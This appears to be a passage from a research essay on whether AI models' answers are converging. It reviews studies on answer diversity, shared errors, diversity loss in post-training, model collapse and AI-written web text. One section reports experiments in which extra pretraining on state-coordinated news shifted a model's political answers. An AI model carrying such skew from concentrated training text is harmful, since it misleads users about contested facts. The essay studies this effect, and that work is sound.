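Residents may now ask a chatbot for the arguments about their town's pipes, and they will hear only the positions in its answers. The last step in the forecast is that later models will be trained on a narrower record. Models trained on today's fairly broad web already give rather similar answers, so similarity alone does not show that their sources have narrowed. It can come from the pretraining text or from post-training, which teaches a model to prefer some answers to others.

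### How many different claims models make

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and figures from the history of 12 countries. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests on every topic. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims with the same meaning.

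A simple count of groups would give a claim that appears once as much weight as one that appears a thousand times. Wright and colleagues instead used Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group i. If a model makes ten claims equally often, its diversity is 10. If one claim makes up 91 percent of the total and the other nine make up 1 percent each, its diversity is only about 1.6.

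| Source of the claims | Estimated average diversity |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| Models given search results to read | 1,596 |
| Up to 40 top Google results | 3,111 |

The best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, much closer to the search results. Newer models tended to score higher than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. This is good evidence against the idea that models have steadily become narrower, although the newest models in the study date from 2025.

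Smaller models scored higher for variety than larger ones. Some of that variety may be worthless, because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones, and small models probably make more mistakes.

The study also contains signs that sources matter. Search results helped models most on countries for which the results were varied. Wright and colleagues also compared answers about eight countries with Wikipedia. For five of the countries, the answers reflected the English edition significantly more than the local-language edition. The researchers asked in English, so the answers may understate how much the models learned from local sources.

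### Different models, similar answers

A reader can make up for one narrow model by asking another, unless the second gives much the same answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, from close to 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones.

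For 79 percent of the requests, a model's answers had an average similarity to one another above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an imaginary phone case. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

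Jiang and colleagues compare these scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which they report are between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two answers to the same request will be more alike than that, whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looks at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Models therefore do repeat ideas, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

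Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of their metaphors about time, compared with 90.2 percent for 43 models from the original study. Part of the difference arose because some newer models listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85 percent used the river.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither study measured how many would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid participants but suspected that most of the replies came from language models.

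Simple changes to the request made answers more varied. When the researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea appeared in about 35 percent of classifiable answers, down from 48 percent, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

### The same mistakes

Shared mistakes are more serious than a shared taste in metaphors, because people may take agreement between chatbots as confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

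More recent tests have found similar patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests how well leading models judge which of two answers is better. The errors of models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, so consulting a second company's model added no more independence than consulting a second Gemini model. The average across all six leading models was 0.44, which made them worth about 1.9 independent judges by the formula for correlated sources. The correlation between the errors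 of leading models and weaker open models was only 0.07, so a less accurate model can sometimes be the more useful check.

The figure is even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three forecasters whose errors are this correlated provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation does not reflect a shared flaw, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. These models are also old by late 2026, and forecasting systems have improved a great deal since.

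Models can make the same error without having learned it from the same text. An exam question may have a wrong option that tempts people as well as models, or its answer key may be wrong, in which case the best models will all appear to make the same mistake. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is a clearer example of an error that probably came from shared text.

### What post-training removes

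Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by comparing a base model, which has only been pretrained, with its finished version. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage. The first stage of its post-training uses example answers, the second uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, and the third uses tasks that a program can score.

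The researchers collected 16 answers to each request across 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the share of the base model's variety that remained.

| Material for post-training | After example answers | After paired answers | After scored tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples written by two other models | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Examples from a broader set of sources | 62% | 39% | 34% |
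| Scored tasks only | – | – | 93% |

The version in the second row started from the first version as it stood after training on example answers, by which point it had lost most of its variety. Training on broader examples restored some variety, but training on paired answers then removed most of that gain. Training on scored tasks removed little on its own.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38 percent of the loss was in the variety of correct solutions, compared with 83 percent on a test of following instructions. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, but the finished models' stories were much more alike. That is an improvement for a person who wants one story, but it may not be for a magazine that receives a thousand of them.

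Variety fell especially steeply on requests about contested values, by 78 percent in the version that learned from two other models. This is the loss that matters most when people ask a chatbot how to weigh higher bills against a risk to children.

Post-training may also explain why larger models often give less varied answers. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger base models gave more varied answers than smaller ones, but after post-training the order reversed.

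In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked base and finished models from eight open families for the best solution to climate change, wording the question 64 different ways. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high in large finished models as in small base models. If a small base model mentioned it in 10 of 100 answers, that increase would bring the number to about 83. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became much rarer.

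On poverty and homelessness, post-training made models more likely to suggest a universal basic income and less likely to suggest reforms affecting landlords. These shifts are averages across model families from several companies, so common post-training methods may favour some kinds of solution over others.

However, the climate requests asked for a single sentence on the best or most promising solution, so a model that consistently picked the strongest option would name the same one every time. It would be more worrying if models still left out political approaches when asked for a full range of options. Peter and colleagues asked four newer commercial models to brainstorm very different solutions before answering. This brought back some of the missing subjects, but the models still seldom mentioned alternative economic systems.

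### Whether the sameness was there already

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn their favourite answers in pretraining and that post-training only reveals and strengthens them. They gave a base model about 950 general example answers and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they tested. The model then clearly favoured one metaphor for four of the five topics, including the river for time.

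They also tried to change the favourites. After they added one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared it to a river in 48 of 100 answers. The sandwich became common only when they repeated the example five to seven times. A single extra example of an existing favourite raised its share to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic. Fortier and colleagues also report that they could make base models converge on favourite answers through prompting alone.

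These results fit those from Olmo 3. A base model can favour the river metaphor and still produce many others, which post-training then makes rarer. But Fortier and colleagues' early analysis found that how often a comparison occurs in the training text does not by itself predict which one a model will favour.

AI firms already commission much of the material used in post-training. The Olmo 3 results suggest that post-training examples from few sources can remove much of a model's variety, even if its pretraining text is broad. A few firms buying such examples could therefore narrow what models say, even if they hired no reporters.

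### State-controlled media in the training text

The most direct evidence that a dominant producer of text can change models' answers concerns governments. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large collection of training text, for passages that matched news scripted or coordinated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent of the total, and in up to 24 percent of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. A producer can thus be a small part of the web and still supply much of a model's training text on one subject, and a town's only newspaper could supply nearly all of the text on its council.

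Waight and colleagues next tested whether this text affects answers by further pretraining an open model, Llama 2, on state-coordinated news. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. According to *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority, one such model called China an autocracy before the extra training and a democracy afterwards. The researchers warn that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the same text in an ordinary training set.

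They also put the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each was originally in, and found the Chinese one more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. Both answers in each comparison came from the same model, so the company's politics can't easily explain the difference, though its post-training may vary between languages.

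The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries with one dominant language and found that answers in the local language favoured the government more where the media were less free. They found the same pattern when they repeated the test with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

A government is a more extreme case than an AI firm that pays reporters, because it can tell many outlets to publish the same account and punish anyone who contradicts it. Five rival AI firms could do neither, unless they all wanted to suppress the same story. The Chinese evidence shows that concentrated text can shift a model, but it is a poor guide to how far commissioned journalism would shift one.

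Newspapers and broadcasters that block crawlers may be making the problem worse. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, examined pages from government-funded and government-run news sites in a large public set of training text. Among the English pages, the share from state-controlled outlets, rather than editorially independent ones such as the BBC, rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The latest jump began in late 2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to independent outlets opting out of crawling.

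The 93 percent figure depends partly on how the researchers classified outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and the organisation behind Voice of America had just moved from independent to controlled. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. All these outlets together supplied only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025, so they probably have little influence on most English answers. Their share is far larger in languages with less text online, at 17.8 percent of pages in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian.

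State media can also influence a model while it answers. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult about territorial disputes, the answers moved toward that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect.

How often AI products consult such outlets is less certain. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) reports that AI systems asked in a country's own language cite state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic, based on 2,961 citations in 16 countries. A separate test in the study, using data from the marketing company Ahrefs, found no significant effect.

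### The outlook of a model's maker

Models also differ according to who made them. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models from different regions rate political figures. The regions mostly have different main languages, so the effect of language is hard to separate from other causes. A company chooses the text its model is trained on, the languages the model supports and the rules on what it may say. Russia's YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may shape it more than they shape a model built for many languages.

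Laws can also affect a model's answers, separately from its sources. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that China requires AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. If a Chinese model refuses to discuss a protest, its training data may have included plenty about the protest, and the refusal may come from post-training. In that case, more varied sources would not change the answer.

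### Paying for a wider range of answers

An AI firm can also spend money to make model answers more varied. In 2025 researchers at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading models. Meta then paid for and published Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons in which people from five countries chose between model answers.

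The usual way of collecting such comparisons can leave out views that people hold. If every answer tells a town to replace its pipes at once, a person who would rather spread the cost over 20 years cannot express that view. Meta's researchers therefore prompted a model to write deliberately different answers for people to choose from. Their dataset is public, so outsiders can check it for missing views.

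Varied data helps only if the training method preserves the variety. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the first plan for the pipes and 40 percent prefer the second. A model trained to give the most popular answer will choose the first plan every time, even though the data records both preferences.

Another option is to pay for specialised models. ClimateGPT, a model tuned to answer climate questions, came closest to the base models' mix of subjects among the finished models that Peter and colleagues tested, although it too neglected some subjects.

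### Telling narrow sources from narrow tuning

A finished model that always gives one position may have been trained only on text arguing that position, or it may have been trained on text arguing several and learned to give one. In this simplified example, writers have argued for either five positions on a town's water or only one, and a developer tunes the same base model in two ways.

| Positions in the pretraining text | Positions in the base model's answers | After tuning that rewards one answer | After tuning that preserves variety |
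|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers can tell the two rows apart by either examining the base model or doing a second round of tuning, but not by looking only at a model tuned to give one answer. The developer can fix the problem in the first row in a few weeks with better examples, while the second requires someone to find the missing arguments.

The climate results seem to fit the first row, because base models did mention political solutions. The state media results seem to fit the second more closely, because extra pretraining text changed the answers and the effect depends on the language of the question. For ordinary English questions, comparisons of base and finished models better support post-training as the cause of today's narrow range of answers. For questions about politics in countries without a free press, the pretraining text probably matters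 more.

People without access to a base model can try a rougher test by giving a chatbot documents that argue all five positions and asking what the town should consider. If it still presents only one position, the tuning is probably the cause. If it presents all five, its training data may have lacked material on the others, although the documents may only have prompted it to use arguments that were already in that data.

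Researchers could test a more specific prediction of the forecast as publishing changes. If AI firms' purchases narrow the record, base models' answers should become less varied on recent events but stay as varied as before on events from the 2010s, when many more newsrooms were operating. A change in tuning would be more likely to affect both periods alike. Recent events always have less written about them at first, so researchers would have to compare events of the same age, such as two council elections that each took place three years before the end of training for the model being asked about it.

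## What happens when models learn from earlier models' output

Later models will learn about council elections from reporters' articles and from earlier models' text about the same elections. In 2023 researchers began warning that training on model-written text could make future models useless. Models have kept improving since then, but average ability is weak evidence of whether a model has retained facts that only a few people wrote down.

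### How a rare fact disappears

Suppose that 1,000 articles discuss a town's water and only one reports lead at a kitchen tap. A model learns from them and writes 1,000 new articles, repeating each claim about as often as it appeared in the originals, so each new article has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the lead. On average one will, and two or three might, but the chance that none will is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. The next model learns only from the new articles. If none of them mentions the lead, neither that model nor any later one trained the same way can learn about it.

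If the fact survives the first round, it runs a similar risk in the next.

| Articles that mention the fact at the start | Chance it has vanished after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 in 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 in 1,000 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The average number of articles that mention the lead stays at one throughout, because the fact tends to become more common in the few cases where it survives. An average over many such facts would therefore not fall, even after most of them had vanished.

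Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this loss of rare content early model collapse. In late model collapse, a model's output barely resembles the original text and is usually much less varied. Chance in sampling is the main cause, but models also make errors that later models learn and add to.

Researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of every passage, and the researchers trained the next model on those continuations, repeating the process over several rounds. When they kept none of the original text, later models predicted real Wikipedia text noticeably worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a model from the first round trained on generated text wrote about St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. When each round included a random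 10 percent of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

### Keeping the original text

In many of the early experiments, researchers discarded the old data after every round, which no developer has to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained series of small models on short children's stories to compare discarding the old data with keeping it. The models' error rose from round to round when each learned only from its predecessor's stories, but stayed level or fell when each learned from the original stories and all the later ones. The larger collection can explain only part of this difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers trained them on an equally large collection written entirely by the latest model.

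GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment started with machine-written text. It shows that keeping old data stops the error from growing, but not what happens to rare facts that such stories never contained.

The researchers also proved a version of the result for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each model generates new data for the next. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same error. If the data accumulate, the new data in round *i* make up 1/*i* of the total, and that round adds at most 1/*i*² as much error as the first. The total error therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first round's error, because π²/6 is the limit of the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to a wider range of statistical models.

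| Training data for each new model | Error after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Only the latest model's output, but more of it each round | 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and all output so far | 1 | At most 1.55 | At most 1.63 |

In the town example, keeping the old articles means the report of lead stays in the collection, but it can still become harder to learn from. If each of ten rounds adds 1,000 articles, there is about a 5 percent chance that none of the new ones mentions the lead. The original report would then be one article in 11,000.

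Gerstgrasser and colleagues found something similar with pictures of faces. When they kept the old pictures, the generated images still showed major differences between faces, such as gender, but glasses and accessories faded.

### Why researchers still disagree

Researchers define "collapse" differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

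The same difference explains much of the apparent conflict with *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), which reports that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. It compares results with those of a model trained on the same amount of real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count an error that settles at 1.64 times its starting level as a success, but it fails this stricter standard. Researchers still use the stricter standard, for example in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which studies several models that learn from one another's output.

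Some of the disagreement is mathematical. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping all the data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that other models can still collapse badly. The amount of real data also matters. Ten percent was nearly enough in the Wikipedia experiment, but in a test in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors kept building up with 10 percent fresh data. A summary in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (October 2026) lists three conditions that decide the outcome: the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the growth of the training set.

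Developers can meet these conditions more easily in some fields than others. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes new exercises, which are then paired with verified answers and added to everything collected so far. This suits subjects such as mathematics, where a machine can check the answers. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume a developer who controls the whole process, knows which model wrote the text, or has correct answers to compare it with. A developer who copies pages from the web often has none of these.

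Total collapse is not a realistic danger. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how many rounds of repeated sampling it would take to eliminate everything except a single item, and the number grows with the amount and variety of the data. With about a quadrillion words and word fragments of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a collapse.

But a larger collection does not protect a fact that appears only once. If a model writes as many pages as it read, the chance that such a fact vanishes in the first round is about 37 percent, whether there are a thousand pages or a trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expect models to lose some rare content even if average performance holds up, though they do not know how much. Schaeffer gives this warning despite thinking the danger of collapse has been exaggerated, and also worked on the experiments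 that showed the benefit of keeping old data.

An archive also preserves only what somebody has written. AI firms can keep training on reporting from 2015. But if no reporter attends a council meeting in 2028 and a chatbot summarises the official minutes, the archive will contain that summary instead of a reporter's account.

### One model or several

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several different models preserve knowledge better than one. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same small model. Each copy trained on its share and wrote a continuation of every passage in it. The researchers then pooled and shuffled all the continuations and divided them equally among the copies for the next round of training.

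They ran ten rounds and measured the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text that none of them had trained on. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so a lower score means better prediction.

The single model started out best because it had learned from all the text, but it soon got worse. The group of 16 started badly, since each model had only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. A group of four had the best average over ten rounds, with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. The single model had the best average only over the first three rounds with OPT-125m and the first two with GPT-2. When Hodel and West continued to 20 rounds with OPT-125m, the group size that did best kept rising.

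Replacing 10 percent of the model-written text in each round with original human text helped the single model most and narrowed the differences between the groups. Neither this change nor making the models' word choices more random had much effect on the best number of models.

With a larger version of OPT, the single model deteriorated faster, and 16 models did best over ten rounds. Hodel and West conclude that variety among models becomes more valuable as models and datasets grow. Their GPT-2 results support this only for model size, because giving GPT-2 models more text reduced the best number of models.

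The larger groups may have done better for two reasons. Models trained on different text can learn something new from each other's output. Each model in a larger group also trains on less text, which limits the harm once that text is bad. Hodel and West tested the amount of data separately and found that it could not fully explain the results. They also found that two models trained on different text did better than two trained on the same text, and that adding more models trained on the same text did not prevent collapse.

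Having five AI firms instead of one would therefore add little protection if all five trained on the same web pages. Exclusive reporting might help, because each firm's model would learn information the others lacked, and that information could reach the other models through what the firm's users publish. This is a point in favour of having several rival patrons, although the other firms would get the claims without the reporting behind them.

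The experiment differs greatly from current practice. Its models had 124 to 355 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Hodel and West estimate that leading models have trillions and learn from about a million times as much text. After the first round, at least 90 percent of the experiment's training text came from models, whereas AI firms can keep using their archives. The random division also gave the models no specialities, so the results may understate how much a model trained by doctors and one trained by engineers could learn from each other.

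Perplexity is also an average, so the four-model group may have predicted ordinary sentences better without remembering more rare facts. Hodel and West also compared the spread of the models' scores on the original passages, as a sign of how much variety the models represented. Larger groups had a wider spread, but it narrowed in every group over the ten rounds.

### When people learn from the AI too

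In these experiments, nobody reads what the models write. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, which Acemoglu and colleagues published in April 2026, models a population that learns from an AI while the AI learns from the population. Everyone starts with a separate and equally good estimate of some quantity, such as the lead in a town's water. After that, people only hear from one another and from the AI. Two equations describe how the AI's answer, *a*, and each person's belief, *p*, change:

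a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × Σ αⱼ pⱼ(t)

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) × Σ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ × a(t)

In the first equation, ρ is the share of the AI's previous answer that it keeps, so a low ρ means fast retraining. The training weight αⱼ is the share of the training data that reflects person *j*'s belief. In the second equation, βᵢ is how much person *i* relies on the AI, and Tᵢⱼ is how much *i* listens to *j* compared with other people. Everyone eventually agrees on one answer, and the model measures how far it is from the best possible answer, which is the simple average of all the starting estimates.

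Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority, so its estimates should determine 67 percent of the final answer. Suppose also that people are ten times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to a member of the other. Without an AI, the majority's estimates have 78 percent of the influence, because its members mostly hear one another.

If we add an AI whose training data reflect the two groups in proportion to their size, the equations give the majority the following shares of influence.

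| | Majority relies on the AI for 90%, minority for 10% | Majority relies on the AI for 10%, minority for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) | 55% | 83% |
| Slow retraining (ρ = 0.99) | 66% | 68% |

With fast retraining, the two results, 83 percent and 55 percent, are both further from the 67 percent target than the 78 percent without an AI. Changing the training weights can't fix both, because giving the majority less weight would bring the 83 percent down toward the target but push the 55 percent further below it. A developer who doesn't know which group relies on the AI more therefore can't tell whether a change in the weights would reduce the error or increase it.

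Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. Some range of training weights improves the final answer across a whole range of social divisions and patterns of reliance if retraining is slower than a critical speed, but no range does if it is faster.

Slow retraining works because the AI's first answer comes from people's original, separate estimates, and an AI that updates slowly mostly keeps that answer. Keeping the original data in the training set has a similar benefit. Slow retraining also has no downside in the model, which assumes that no new information arrives. A real AI that barely updated for five years would miss five years of news, so the result is a better reason to limit how much an AI learns from its own influence than to retrain it less often.

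The proof also requires the range to include very divided societies. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, people in the most divided society must be more than 40 times as likely to have a connection within their group as outside it. Acemoglu and colleagues say this condition simplifies the proof and may not be necessary.

They then compare one global AI with separate local ones. Suppose the larger group consists of engineers, who know about water pipes, and the smaller one of nurses, who know about illness. Ideally, the engineers would have all the influence on questions about pipes and the nurses all the influence on those about illness. But a single AI with one set of training weights gives each group the same influence on both subjects. If the engineers have 67 percent of the influence on pipes, they also have 67 percent on illness, which leaves the nurses with only 33 percent.

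Without any AI, the two figures are 78 and 22 percent, which also add up to 100. Local AIs improve both figures, so the total exceeds 100. Each local AI is trained on the group that knows its subject, and that group trusts it more. A single AI that replaces the local ones must therefore do worse on at least one subject. If each group gives its own AI a weight of 50 percent and the other group's AI a weight of 20 percent, the figures are 93 percent for pipes and 75 percent for illness, even with fast retraining.

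A real chatbot can learn to rely on engineers about pipes and on nurses about illness, which the global AI in the model can't do. The loss is more plausible for thousands of local questions where nothing in the text shows who knows best. Acemoglu and colleagues give local newspapers as an example of a local aggregator. A town's newspaper editor may know which official has been wrong about the water before, while a chatbot that serves the whole country might have only the official's press releases.

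### How much of the web AI has written

Training on earlier models' output matters more if models write much of the text that developers collect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, dating from 2019 to 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, uses about 490,000 English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new websites.

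| Study | Pages counted | Share that AI wrote or edited |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |

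The two estimates for English pages, 10 and 33 percent, differ widely even though both teams used the same detection program, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, corrected for the AI text that detectors miss, and left out very short pages. Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages with significant signs of AI. The estimates for new pages are closer, but Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and that these are not a random sample.

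AI text is spreading unevenly. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 30 percent of .com pages but only about 6 percent of pages on American government and university domains. The figure is 12 percent for the few hundred sites at the centre of the web's network of links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 percent for the least connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local groups and individuals. Developers who favour well-known sites will collect less AI text than the overall share suggests, but they will also collect less from the small sites that might hold the only account of a local event.

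The share of AI text is a poor measure of the knowledge that developers are losing. A reporter who attends a council meeting and has a chatbot tidy the article still adds an independent source, but a blogger who rewrites a chatbot's summary by hand does not, even though a detector may classify the post as human-written.

### When paid writers use AI

An AI firm could try to avoid training on earlier models' output by paying people to write, but some of those writers would use AI too. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. A detector found AI use in roughly 9 percent of the articles, mostly at small local outlets. Their reporting is the hardest to replace, but the figure doesn't show whether AI replaced any reporting or only helped with the writing.

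There is less evidence about people who write or answer questions to order. In the small trial where participants were paid for metaphors about time, the researchers suspected that language models wrote most of the replies. The experts who write training exercises have a similar temptation to use models, especially where subcontracting has reduced the pay to a few yuan an item. Outsiders can't measure how many do so, because AI firms keep the exercises private.

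An exercise written with AI can still be valuable. If a tax lawyer drafts a problem with a chatbot and then checks every line against the law, the AI firm gets what it needed. But the firm would pay the same price to a lawyer who just pasted in the chatbot's answer, and it would then be buying back its own model's output, including any mistakes.

Detectors can't reliably tell such cases apart. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it as machine-written. The writer denied using AI, and the organisers had not decided when Visokay and colleagues described the case. An AI firm could learn more by asking contributors for evidence of their work, such as interview recordings or laboratory results, than by analysing their style.

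### Better on average

Measures of model ability have kept improving, even though AI text has been spreading across the web faster since early 2025 than before. If recycled text were ruining models, the damage should be visible by now. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's base models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

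Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have also improved steadily on this kind of measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Reasoning depends heavily on post-training, so the prediction results are more direct evidence about pretraining.

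These results rule out a general collapse so far, but recycled text may still have done harm that developers offset with better methods, better filters and more computing power. Models might have improved even faster with the same amount of new human writing instead. Nobody outside the AI firms can make that comparison, since it would mean training two large models that differ only in the text they learn from.

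A model's average error can also improve while rare knowledge disappears. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains a rare fact, and a model's prediction error is 3 on those pages and 1 on the rest. The next model's error doubles to 6 on the rare pages and falls by 1 percent to 0.99 on the others. The average error falls from 1.0002 to about 0.9905, so the new model looks almost 1 percent better. OpenAI's measure is even less informative about local history or politics, because it uses only code.

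A better test would track the same facts from one model to the next. A developer could choose facts that appeared on one, ten or a thousand pages of a 2015 web crawl, then check how many from each group each new base model can still state. Larger models retain more facts, so as models grow, they should state more of the single-page ones. If they stated fewer of those but more of the common ones, the average across all the facts would hide the loss of rare ones.

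The same approach would work for minority positions. If a tenth of the people who wrote about a town's pipes in 2015 wanted to replace them slowly, roughly a tenth of a base model's continuations on the subject should contain that view. If the share fell from one model to the next, that would be a sign of narrowing, unless the developer had added newer articles in which fewer people held the view.

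## Ways to keep sources numerous and independent

Tests can show that models are losing rare facts or minority positions, but by then newsrooms that might have recorded more of them may have closed. Most proposals for acting earlier concern funding, including who must pay for text and who decides where the money goes.

### A right to refuse

A publisher can charge an AI firm only if it can withhold its pages, so fees per crawl, such as those Cloudflare is developing, depend on blocking crawlers that do not pay. The fees would replace some of the income that publishers have lost, which would weaken the first link in the forecast. But blocking is unreliable. Open Markets Institute reports that the rate at which AI bots bypass voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3 to 12.9 percent in six months. Radsch and Longman, in *Washington Monthly*, think Cloudflare's tools could still help journalists,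 but warn that small and local publications lack the resources to negotiate fair terms or go to court.

Keller (2026), in *Abundance vs. Scarcity*, objects that charging for access favours large publishers with bargaining power and closes off knowledge that anyone can now use. But his organisation, Open Future, has proposed that museums and archives charge AI companies for bulk access to out-of-copyright works, because crawlers are costing these institutions money.

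Fees can also protect the largest AI firms from competition. The data broker Exa charges $1 per 1,000 pages, so a collection of three billion pages would cost $3 million. OpenAI could easily pay that, but a university laboratory might not be able to. A fee set as a share of revenue would avoid this problem.

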